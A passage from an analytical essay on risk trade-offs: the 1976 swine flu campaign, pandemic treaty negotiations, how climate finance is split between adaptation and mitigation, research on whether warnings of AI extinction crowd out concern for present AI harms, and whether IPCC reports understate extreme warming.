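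Officials had to act on what they knew in March, though Ford's decision looks foolish with hindsight. The influenza pandemic of 1957 killed about 116,000 Americans. If the campaign could have prevented half that many deaths, or 58,000, in a pandemic of the same size, it would have saved more lives than it took, on average, as long as the chance of such a pandemic was above about 1 in 1,900. At a 1% chance, it would have saved an expected 580 lives at about $230,000 each in dollars of the time. A government could reasonably pay that, even though it would expect 99 in 100 such alarms to end without a pandemic.

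This calculation leaves out trust. People who see a government vaccinate millions against a disease that never arrives, and harm some of them, may refuse the next vaccine, including one for measles. No figure exists for this loss of trust, which would harm routine programmes.

Officials could have reduced the harm from being wrong. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg 1978), a review written for the government, criticised them for treating making the vaccine and using it as one decision. The government could have made and stored the doses, then vaccinated people only if the virus appeared somewhere else. That would have kept most of the protection, though with some weeks' delay if a pandemic had begun, and it would have spared the 450 people who fell ill. Manufacture is slow and has to start early, but vaccination carries the medical risk, so officials have more reason to wait for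 evidence before starting it.

### The Pandemic Agreement

Countries have not yet settled how to share the costs and benefits of preparing. WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after the United States announced it was leaving the organisation, but they postponed the hardest part to an annex on pathogens. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data on dangerous new pathogens and in return get access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. No country can ratify the agreement until negotiators finish the annex, according to Deutschlandfunk's *WHO-Chef Tedros fordert Ratifizierung von Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026).

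The dispute is mostly between richer and poorer countries. According to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), richer countries want scientists to have quick, easy access to pathogen data, because Chinese researchers' early release of the coronavirus genome in January 2020 helped companies develop vaccines so fast. Poorer countries remember that rich ones then bought enough doses to cover their populations several times over. Some want a database open only to users who sign contracts with WHO. Those contracts might oblige companies to supply some of their products at reduced cost.

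These countries have a reasonable case. They do much of the surveillance with health budgets that cannot cover tuberculosis, and without a guarantee, the resulting protection may go mainly to others. But in a fast pandemic, a contract that delays research by even a few weeks could lead to more deaths everywhere.

Nine rounds of talks since July 2025 have produced no agreement on the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* reports, and negotiators plan to meet again in January, February and March 2027. They now aim to finish it in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

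## How climate finance is divided between adaptation and emissions cuts

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed on the principle that climate aid should be balanced between adaptation and emissions cuts, and they have since promised to double and then triple the money for adaptation. Mail & Guardian reports that adaptation received $28.2–31.7 billion in 2024, or around 30% of that year's public climate finance. By contrast, governments have never agreed what share of health aid should go to pandemic preparedness.

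### What each kind of spending buys

A sea wall protects only the town behind it, but it does so as soon as it is finished, whereas closing a coal plant helps everyone on Earth slightly and much later. In *Lifting the taboo on adaptation*, a 2007 commentary in *Nature*, Pielke, Prins and colleagues wrote that emissions cuts would take many decades to have a discernible effect on the climate. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gave a shorter delay of about 20 years for global temperature. On either estimate, someone whose house floods in 2030 gains almost nothing from the cuts that governments make today.

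Mitigation is the main guard against extreme warming. A sea wall protects only up to the water level it was designed for, whereas cutting emissions lowers the odds of every high temperature, including those no planner allowed for. At COP30 in Belém in 2025, governments acknowledged some progress in lowering projected warming. According to the UN climate convention's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (UNFCCC, 2026), some projections made before the Paris Agreement pointed to more than 4°C of warming, compared with 2.3–2.5°C now. The lower range assumes that every country fully carries out its latest pledge, and projections based on current policies are higher.

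Private money favours mitigation because a solar farm sells electricity and can repay a lender, while a sea wall earns no revenue because it protects people whether or not they pay. UNEP estimated that $1 spent on coastal protection can prevent $14 of damage, according to Mail & Guardian's *Developing nations at risk as climate adaptation finance lags* (2025), but investors don't receive those savings. Down To Earth's *$305 billion needed, $28 billion delivered* (2026) reports that public funding for adaptation drew in only $3.2 billion of private money in 2024. UNEP thinks private investors could close just 15–20% of the funding gap for adaptation that serves the public, according to allAfrica's *UNEP Warns Developing Countries Face Widening Climate Adaptation Funding Crisis* (2026), and developing countries would pay for part of that.

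This is a good argument for directing public grants to adaptation, since few others will pay for it. Donors have often lent the money instead. Loans made up 55% of adaptation finance in 2024, and about half of the lending was on commercial terms. A government that borrows for a sea wall must repay the loan from tax revenue, which the next flood may reduce.

### What the models find

In 2009 de Bruin, Dellink and Tol published AD-DICE, a version of Nordhaus's climate-economy model DICE that treats adaptation as a separate choice. The original has one damage figure for each level of warming, which implicitly assumes that people adapt as well as they can. AD-DICE splits that figure into the cost of adaptation and the damage that remains after it. The model then optimizes spending on adaptation and emissions cuts together. In the results, adaptation prevents most of the potential cost of climate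 change in earlier periods, and emissions cuts do so in later ones.

*Adaptation Can Help Mitigation* used another model, AD-WITCH, to find the cheapest plan for stabilising greenhouse gases at the equivalent of 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. In that plan, investment in mitigation came first and heavy spending on adaptation followed a few decades later. Mitigation has to start early because it works slowly, whereas much adaptation can wait until the damage is closer. The previous result therefore does not mean that governments should adapt first and cut emissions afterwards. The study took the target as given, so it could not test whether the target was worth its cost.

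Spending too much on adaptation can also do harm. *How Harmful are Adaptation Restrictions* (de Bruin and Dellink, 2009) found that substantial over-investment was very costly, because each further bit of protection costs sharply more than the last. If, for illustration, the cost rose with the cube of the share of damage prevented, preventing 90% of the damage would cost 27 times as much as preventing 30%. Strong defences can also attract people into danger. In a 2008 exchange about New Orleans, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. saw good reason not to build the strongest possible defences, because they would encourage more development in a vulnerable place.

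These findings leave open what happens at very high warming. AD-DICE reproduces DICE when adaptation is optimal, so it shares the damage formula that Weitzman criticised for giving mild results at extreme temperatures. UNEP warns that some losses become unavoidable once people and ecosystems can no longer cope. An LSE commentary on UNEP's 2025 findings concluded that "we cannot adapt our way out of the climate crisis". The models support spending on both adaptation and emissions cuts, in amounts that change over time, rather than the equal split that negotiators chose because it was simple and looked fair.

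### When adaptation looked like surrender

In the 1980s policymakers regarded adaptation as an important option, but by the early 1990s many supporters of emissions cuts thought it morally suspect. In 1992, shortly before he became US vice-president, Al Gore called it "a kind of laziness". Richard Klein of the Stockholm Environment Institute told Pacific Standard that people thought adaptation "meant giving up on mitigation efforts". Adaptation was neglected in research too. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) acknowledged that the literature on how much adaptation could achieve was less developed than that on mitigation.

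The taboo on adaptation rested on a fear that people who felt protected would stop cutting emissions, which researchers have since tested in experiments. In 2007, Pielke and three co-authors did not test this, but argued that the taboo had become untenable whatever its effect on mitigation. Past emissions had made some warming unavoidable. Populations were growing on coasts and in dry regions, so more people would be exposed even in a stable climate. The countries in most danger were also asking for help, as they had in the Delhi Declaration of 2002.

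The commentary's best example is the Philippines, where officials had begun to worry about a sea-level rise of 1–3 millimetres a year while groundwater pumping was making the land sink by several centimetres a year or more. Even 3 centimetres of sinking a year is ten times the fastest of those rates of sea-level rise. The commentary also cites an estimate that the number of people at risk of malaria would double by 2080 without any climate change, and that warming would add at most 7%. Campaigners who used malaria as a main reason to cut emissions were therefore citing a problem to which warming contributed little.

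These examples concern chronic harm at moderate warming, where local causes often dominate. They offer little evidence about warming of 4°C or more, when a problem that began with groundwater could become mainly a climate problem. The commentary made a good case for spending more on adaptation but a much weaker one for spending less on mitigation.

Pielke (2008), in *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*, quotes Gore telling *The Economist* that he used to think adaptation "subtracted from our efforts on prevention". Pielke welcomed the change of mind but thought adaptation funding would stay small as long as governments treated adaptation as a consequence of failing to cut emissions. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that preceded the Paris Agreement, international funds paid more readily for measures with global benefits than for those with local ones, and a village that needed a better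 drain for ordinary storms did not qualify.

### The promises and the money

The Paris Agreement's wording on balancing adaptation and emissions cuts is weak. Article 9 says that developed countries "shall provide" finance, but only that this finance "should aim to achieve a balance". The article sets no percentage or date for that balance, so no donor can clearly be in breach.

The Green Climate Fund, the largest fund under the UN climate convention, has a more exact rule. In 2014 its board decided to aim for an equal split over time between mitigation and adaptation, and to reserve at least half of the adaptation money for especially vulnerable countries, including the least developed countries, small island states and African states. The board measures the split in grant equivalents, so a cheap loan counts only for the subsidy it contains. A $100 million loan to a solar company that contained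 a $30 million subsidy would balance a $30 million grant for flood defences, although 77% of the cash had gone to mitigation. The fund has stayed fairly close to its target on this measure, while mitigation receives more at face value. The fund approves only a few billion dollars a year, and most climate finance passes through aid ministries and development banks that have no such rule. Governments agreed to try to triple the annual payments of the convention's funds from their 2022 level by 2030, which would extend the rule's reach.

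At Glasgow in 2021, governments urged rich countries to double adaptation finance from its 2019 level by 2025, to about $40 billion. UNEP's *Adaptation Gap Report 2025* (2025) found that this finance had fallen from $28 billion in 2022 to $26 billion in 2023, and projected that donors would miss the goal if the trend continued. A year later, UNEP judged that they could still meet it, and noted that development banks had probably lent much more in 2025. Meeting the goal would take a rise of 26–42% in one year, after a rise of only $1 billion the year before, while many governments were cutting aid. According to Carbon Brief, official data will not show whether donors met it until 2027.

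The COP30 decision "calls for efforts" to triple adaptation finance by 2035. The least developed countries had asked for at least $120 billion a year in grants by 2030, and a later draft would have tripled the 2025 level by 2030. Governments then delayed the deadline by five years and dropped the baseline, according to Carbon Brief. Devex points out that the decision does not say wealthy countries must provide the money, although the same paragraph urges them to increase their contributions.

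No baseline has been set, and the choice could change the amount of finance by up to $35 billion a year. UNEP estimates that developing countries will need $305 billion a year for adaptation by 2035, or $420 billion after inflation. The table shows the amount under each of three possible baselines.

| Baseline | Tripled sum in 2035 | Share of the $420 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $28.2 billion (low estimate for 2024) | $85 billion | 20% |
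| $31.7 billion (high estimate for 2024) | $95 billion | 23% |
| $40 billion (the Glasgow goal) | $120 billion | 29% |

Donors who missed the Glasgow goal would therefore owe less under the later promise, unless negotiators choose the goal as the baseline. The poorest countries would do better, since UNEP estimates that tripling their adaptation finance would cover 49–84% of what they and small island states need.

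Negotiators failed to settle the baseline at COP31 in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). The proposed overall agreement, which called for more adaptation money, collapsed mainly because countries could not agree whether to mention fossil fuels. Pielke and colleagues had complained in 2007 that the Kyoto system held adaptation funds "hostage to mitigation", and something similar happened at COP31. But adopting the draft would not have settled the baseline, because the draft had no clear one. Zanetor Agyeman-Rawlings, the Ghanaian minister who spoke for the African countries, said that "a commitment without a baseline cannot be called finance".

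The smaller funds have also received less than was promised. The Adaptation Fund, set up under the Kyoto Protocol, missed its annual target of $300 million in 2025. At COP31, countries pledged about $50 million, roughly 4% of the fund's target of at least $1.2 billion for 2026–2029, according to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026).

Governments agreed in 2022 to create a fund for loss and damage, meaning harm that neither adaptation nor mitigation has prevented. Contributions are voluntary, because governments had stated when adopting the Paris Agreement that its article on loss and damage gave no basis for liability or compensation. The fund's first round covers only about 12% of what developing countries requested. Hürriyet Daily News reports 176 requests, averaging about $16 million. Requests are a poor measure of need, because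 a government may ask for what it thinks the fund can pay, or submit a weak project hoping to get something. The fund's board has set up a regular cycle for raising money, without which one round of grants could use up what it has.

### New money or new labels

A donor can meet an adaptation target by adding money, taking it from mitigation, or relabelling projects it already funds. The totals give little sign that the Glasgow promise added much. Its goal of doubling the 2019 level to $40 billion implies a starting point of about $20 billion, and developed countries' institutions provided an average of $29 billion a year in 2020–2024. The flow in 2024 was no higher than that average, so most of the growth came early, and it had stopped by 2024. The promise may have prevented a fall while other aid was shrinking, but nobody can observe what donors would have given without it.

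Donors can easily relabel projects because they classify their own. They mark adaptation as a "principal" or a "significant" aim, and many then count the whole budget of a principal project and a fixed share, often 40% or 50%, of a significant one. A $100 million road with larger drains might count as $40 million of adaptation if it is marked "significant". If an official changes the mark to "principal", the same road counts as $100 million.

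Donors may spend less on adaptation than they report, and adaptation's true share of climate finance could be well below 30%. In 2021 the aid charity CARE reviewed 112 projects in six countries that donors had reported as adaptation, and concluded that the donors had overstated the sums by about 42%. That percentage is open to dispute, because CARE campaigns for more adaptation money and its reviewers had to judge how much of each project served adaptation. UNEP found in 2026 that only 15 of 111 investments by 13 funds and facilities had a strong adaptation rationale, while 75 treated resilience as a secondary benefit and 21 had no direct adaptation focus.

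A stricter definition of adaptation would reduce the padding but could exclude useful work. Pielke (2005), in *Misdefining ‘‘climate change’’*, argued that the UN convention's narrow definition of climate change creates a bias against adaptation policies. Many things that protect people from a warmer climate, such as clinics, sound roofs and managed groundwater, would be worth building without any warming. Some of UNEP's 75 projects may be of this kind. Counting all such work would let officials call almost any development project adaptation, while counting none of it would mean going back to paying only for the part of a flood that warming caused.

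Measuring results would avoid some of this argument. At COP30 governments adopted 59 indicators of progress on adaptation, and at COP31 they assigned a technical task force to improve them. But the COP30 text specifies that the indicators create no new financial obligations, and testing them is voluntary.

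## Does worry about catastrophe crowd out concern for present harm?

Al Gore once thought talk of adaptation weakened the case for cutting emissions. Richards and colleagues think talk of extinction by AI distracts from harms AI already causes. Both arguments assume that people have a limited amount of concern, an idea psychologists have tested.

### The finite pool of worry

In the 1990s the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that someone who becomes more worried about one threat will worry less about others. Early evidence fitted this hypothesis fairly well. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews studies in which concern about climate change fell in Britain and the United States during the recession that began in 2008. The rival view is that worry about one danger makes people more alert to others.

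Researchers usually apply the hypothesis to a near, vivid threat that displaces a distant one. Critics of extinction warnings expect a distant, abstract threat to displace near ones. If worry were a fixed quantity, either could happen. But if the more vivid threat always displaces the less vivid one, talk of extinction should do little to reduce concern about present harms.

### Climate concern during the pandemic

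Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020, before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Three of four measures of how serious people considered climate change did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness "for you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, a very small effect. People became slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. During a lockdown, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, against 33% for COVID-19.

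The study has no comparison group unaffected by the pandemic. Youth climate strikes and Britain's net-zero law came between the two surveys and may have raised concern, hiding a fall. The surveys also measured how real and serious people thought climate change was, not how worried they felt.

Attention did fall in Britain, where the share of tweets containing the word "climate" dropped from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the following months. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that in the United States, Italy and China, people paid less attention to climate change as they paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, but they did not worry less about climate change. An early version of the work, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), found that people whose worry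 about COVID-19 rose tended to worry more about climate change too.

That early version also found that heavier coverage of COVID-19 went with less coverage of climate change and terrorism but more coverage of unemployment and the economy. The pandemic was damaging the economy, so stories about one led to stories about the other. Present and future harms from AI share a subject, so a warning about extinction might likewise lead to stories about biased software.

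Other studies of Twitter are less reassuring. Oleg Smirnov of Stony Brook University counted 8 million tweets mentioning climate change in 2019, 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, according to TBR News Media's *D. None of the Above*. He took this as support for the finite pool of worry, though tweet counts are a better measure of attention than of worry. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) found less fear and anxiety in climate tweets when COVID-19 surged. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. It could reflect a change in who was tweeting, since people who are anxious about a virus may stop posting about the climate.

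A lasting loss of attention may also reduce concern. CU Boulder (2020) describes experiments in which even briefly drawing people's attention to an environmental risk made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing. Support for policy may be easier to displace than worry. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite a large European experiment in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian military aggression reduced support for climate policies, compared with a message about climate alone. But they also cite a German experiment in which the war in Ukraine did not reduce people's willingness to support climate action.

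### Does hearing about adaptation weaken support for emissions cuts?

Psychologists have tested Gore's worry more directly, by giving people information about adaptation and then asking about mitigation. *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (Carrico, Truelove and colleagues, 2015) reports two such experiments, one about new farming practices and one about cooling public buildings. In the farming experiment, political moderates who read about adaptation gave climate change a higher priority than those in the control groups. That gain did not appear in the second experiment, but neither experiment showed any sign that discussing adaptation lowers support for mitigation.

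Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018), in *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, asked 2,000 Americans whether they would pay a higher petrol tax. Some first heard what adapting would cost them, such as $500 a year in extra electricity bills. A control group heard only that failing to slow climate change could bring an "environmental catastrophe". Information about costs modestly increased support for the tax, according to The Conversation's *Don't be afraid to talk about the costs*. But a message about high costs makes adaptation look unattractive, so a fair test of Gore's fear would involve telling people that sea walls and heat-tolerant crops will protect them well.

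Reassurance may have a different effect from worry. *The Roles of Mental Construal Level Theory*, which reports three experiments with 1,500 Chinese university students, cites earlier findings that attention to adaptation, especially through green technology, reduces students' intentions to limit warming. Those intentions concern personal behaviour, and someone who expects technology to help might fly more but still vote for a carbon tax.

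In surveys, people who support climate adaptation also tend to support mitigation. Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2015), in *Hand in Hand*, found a strong association in two European samples of 616 and 309 people. This makes it unlikely that the public sees the two as competing, but a correlation cannot show what happens to support for one when governments start promoting the other.

### Experiments with headlines about AI

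Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the most direct test for AI, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They conducted three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first and third used Americans, and the second used 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which limits the scope for picking out favourable results afterwards.

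Hoes and Gilardi showed each participant in three treatment groups five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about immediate harms such as bias, and a third about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

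Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. The adjusted P value is the probability of an effect at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many tests in the study. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

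| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
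| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people modestly more worried about catastrophe. Any effects on ratings of immediate harm were mostly increases. Only the 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2 fits the distraction claim, and it just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study did not reproduce it. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, so the experiments do not rule out a small distraction effect on this measure.

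Whichever headlines they had read, participants saw ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses as the most pressing risks. They rated existential harm as less likely than these immediate harms, but gave both about the same score for impact. The similar scores are odd, since existential harm could mean the end of humanity, and they suggest that a ten-point scale leaves little room to express how much worse one outcome is than another.

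The experiment tested the effect of reading five headlines once, so it cannot show what years of such coverage would do. By 2024 the control group had probably seen plenty of it already. In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that the discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems", and "automatically" is a sensible qualification. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, went further and called the distraction claim "simply" untrue, which the experiments cannot establish.

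Studies can also expose people to arguments about existential risk for longer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that tracked how a book talk at Harvard in March 2026 changed the audience's estimates of existential risk and the priority they gave to reducing it. The survey tests whether an hour or so of argument persuades people, but a test of crowding out would also have to ask them about present harms.

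### Messages that move people to act

People who want public pressure for AI rules also need to know which harms will persuade people to sign a petition. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and did best among 18–24-year-olds, who ranked it fourth of six.

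The four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want the public to demand AI regulation, and they say the danger of extinction moved them to act. They would therefore have preferred existential risk to score better, but its poor score does support the campaign strategy they recommend.

The method is also limited because it makes people rank messages against one another, so it cannot show whether even the top-ranked message would lead anyone to act. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can also lower a theme's average a lot, as happened with mental health.

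Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but stayed very low throughout. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much more in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. Search data are volatile, as the researchers acknowledge, but a concern that the public barely shares is unlikely to be displacing the public's other concerns.

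For people who fear a catastrophe, the more realistic danger is that present harms will get all the attention. Trippenbach and colleagues hope instead that anger over chatbots' effects on children will lead to safety tests, audits and liability rules that also guard against larger dangers. They admit that campaigns might stall at parental controls or age limits, much as the campaign against fallout stalled once nuclear tests moved underground.

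### Legislators, grant-makers and newsrooms

The distraction claim is often about institutions, so surveys of individuals can't settle it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a UK House of Lords warning that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. A minister can worry equally about bias and extinction and still have time for only one bill. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

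Government actions after the 2023 warnings point both ways. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangers from advanced systems. At the UK's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers explained that existing international processes and national governments could deal better with the other harms.

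Groups that work on present harms kept receiving grants. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year, up from about $114,000 a year under its 2021 grant. That November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. These grants rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but the groups might have received even more if nobody had warned of extinction.

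Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were also higher after the warnings than in the months before them, but interest in AI was growing generally. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly suggests that ChatGPT may have caused both the worry about extinction and the investment in AI, which weakens the claim that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment and so distracts from present harms. Most of the links between searches about extinction and searches about present harms are too weak to distinguish from zero after controlling for general interest in AI.

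*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news stories with the research papers in a large catalogue of AI risks, and found that journalists gave more prominence than researchers to tangible harms, including misuse, misinformation and harm to the economy and the environment. This does not show whether worry about catastrophe distracts from present harm, because testing that would require comparing what newspapers printed with what they would have printed without that worry.

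It is hard to tell from story counts whether extinction warnings crowd out coverage of present harms. Suppose, as an invented example, that newspapers print 1,000 stories about AI in one year, 400 of them about present harms, and 3,000 the next year, 600 of them about present harms. The share has fallen from 40% to 20%, while the number has risen by half. If ChatGPT caused the whole increase in AI stories, and editors would otherwise have kept the share at 40%, extinction stories displaced 600 stories about present harms. If extinction warnings caused the whole increase, they added 200 stories about present harms.

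Better data could help show whether worry about catastrophe crowds out concern for present harm. Researchers could sort every AI news story, parliamentary hearing and bill by the harm it concerns, then look for a change after the warnings of March and May 2023. Countries where the warnings got little coverage would serve as a comparison. Foundations could label their AI grants by purpose, as aid donors do for health. The most useful evidence would come from funders that moved money from work on bias to work on extinction, since a donor who funds only extinction research may never have considered anything else. Regulators' staffing records would also help, because engineers who can test a hiring algorithm are scarce, and an agency that moves them to testing advanced models may have nobody left to test hiring algorithms.

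## Do IPCC reports understate the worst outcomes?

Governments that weigh extreme warming against present needs take most of their figures from the IPCC, the UN body that reviews climate research every six or seven years. If its reports understate the worst outcomes, these governments will spend too little on preventing them, while people who need help now may lose out if the reports exaggerate.

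### From studies to statements

Several hundred volunteer scientists write the IPCC's reports by assessing published studies, not by doing new research. They work in three groups that cover the physical science, the impacts of warming and ways to cut emissions, and they revise their drafts after comments from outside experts and governments. The scientists can use only studies that journals accepted before a cut-off date, which was 31 January 2021 for the latest physical science report. Each chapter's authors also have to agree on its judgements, so they may weaken or drop a claim that a few of them reject.

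IPCC reports use two sets of terms for uncertainty. Confidence, which runs from "very low" to "very high", describes how good the evidence is and how well the studies agree. Likelihood is a probability. In the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021), "very likely" means 90–100%, "likely" 66–100%, "about as likely as not" 33–66%, "unlikely" 0–33% and "very unlikely" 0–10%. Readers can easily confuse confidence with likelihood. Low confidence in a projection of rapid ice loss means that the evidence is thin, but the loss could still be quite probable.

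Finally, government delegates approve the summary line by line and by consensus, with scientists present to reject wording that contradicts the full report. Because one delegation can hold up a sentence, oil exporters can press for softer text, but small island states can also resist it. The procedure alone therefore does not show whether a summary will understate or overstate the risks.

### What the range for climate sensitivity leaves out

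In its sixth assessment, the IPCC judged climate sensitivity "likely" to be 2.5–4.0°C and "very likely" to be 2.0–5.0°C. On its likelihood scale, this leaves up to a 34% chance that the true value is outside the likely range and up to a 10% chance that it is outside the very likely range. If those chances split evenly between the two ends, there is up to a 17% chance of more than 4.0°C and up to a 5% chance of more than 5.0°C. The IPCC calls values outside the very likely range low-likelihood outcomes. Weitzman warned, with his dismal theorem, that such outcomes can dominate the expected loss.

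Eventual warming is roughly the sensitivity multiplied by the number of doublings of atmospheric carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level of about 280 parts per million (ppm). The table applies this to two concentrations. Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021) write in *Betting on the best case* that the policies governments had announced by 2020 would lead to about 550 ppm, and that many scenarios pass 700 ppm by 2100.

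| Sensitivity | Place in the IPCC's ranges | Eventual warming at 550 ppm | Eventual warming at 700 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0°C | Bottom of very likely range | 1.9°C | 2.6°C |
| 3.0°C | Best estimate | 2.9°C | 4.0°C |
| 4.0°C | Top of likely range | 3.9°C | 5.3°C |
| 5.0°C | Top of very likely range | 4.9°C | 6.6°C |

Warming in 2100 would be lower, because the oceans take centuries to warm fully. But the table shows why Hausfather objected to Gates's reliance on a central estimate. Warming at the top of the very likely range is 2.0°C higher than the best estimate at 550 ppm and 2.6°C higher at 700 ppm.

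The two ranges also limit the chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C. If each range leaves equal chances above and below it, and no more than its label requires, that chance is between 5% and 17%. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives 18% alongside the IPCC's ranges, which is slightly too high to fit them. That figure would fit the pessimistic cases in an earlier scientific review, whose upper bound was 3.9°C on the main assumptions and 4.5°C on others, according to BloombergQuint's *Why Alarm Over Climate Change Is Not Alarmism*.

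Even a perfect range for climate sensitivity would omit some dangers. Hansen (2007), in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, points out that the standard definition includes only fast feedbacks such as clouds, water vapour and sea ice. The definition excludes shrinking ice sheets, changing vegetation and the greenhouse gases that warmer land and seas release.

### The charge of reticence

James Hansen, then a climate scientist at NASA, argued that "scientific reticence" kept glaciologists from speaking publicly about their fears of sea level rise. He had said that sea level would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. When he testified in a lawsuit that car makers had brought against California, their lawyer asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed with him. He couldn't name anyone on the spot, although glaciologists had told him privately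 that they were deeply worried. He said that journals accept cautious papers more readily, and that when John Mercer warned about the West Antarctic ice sheet in 1978, the scientists who called his warning alarmist had more authority than he did.

Hansen's main example was the IPCC's 2007 report, which projected a sea-level rise of 18–59 cm by the 2090s, excluding rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets. The IPCC said it lacked a basis in published work for including them, in a passage from its summary reproduced on RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists. Richard Alley, a lead author, said that many people wanted the IPCC to extrapolate, "but we dug our heels in". Hansen objected that giving precise numbers for part of the problem encouraged the public to treat them as the whole. Many journalists did report that the projected rise had shrunk.

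Hansen's own estimate depended on a guess that ice sheets would add 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015 and that this amount would double every decade. The total would then reach 511 cm by 2095 (1 + 2 + 4 and so on up to 256). If the doubling took twenty years, the total would be only about 50 cm. He admitted he could not prove the ten-year figure, so his paper makes a better case against leaving ice flow out of the range than for a rise of 5 m.

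Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, turned Hansen's complaint into a general hypothesis called "erring on the side of least drama". They suggest that scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one because they value restraint. Fear that sceptics will accuse them of exaggerating may add to the effect. If they are right, assessments would be biased towards understatement even if every author were honest.

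Jehn and colleagues looked for a bias in which temperatures IPCC reports discuss. They counted mentions of each temperature from 1°C upwards and compared its share of mentions with the probability of that much warming. At a greenhouse gas concentration of 700 ppm, warming of 3°C or more had a probability of about two-thirds but received just over 10% of the mentions, and warming of 6°C or more had a probability of 10% but received under 1%. More than half of all mentions were of 1.5°C.

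The count is crude, as its authors acknowledge. Many mentions have nothing to do with global warming levels. For example, one of the three mentions of 8°C in the 2014 impacts report refers to the temperature that suits salmon. Removing false matches would make high warming look even more neglected. But the result depends heavily on the greenhouse gas concentration chosen. Without the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C, which governments requested, mentions and probabilities overlap at about 550 ppm, the level that announced policies implied. Much of the gap may therefore come from the questions governments asked and the choice of a high-emissions future.

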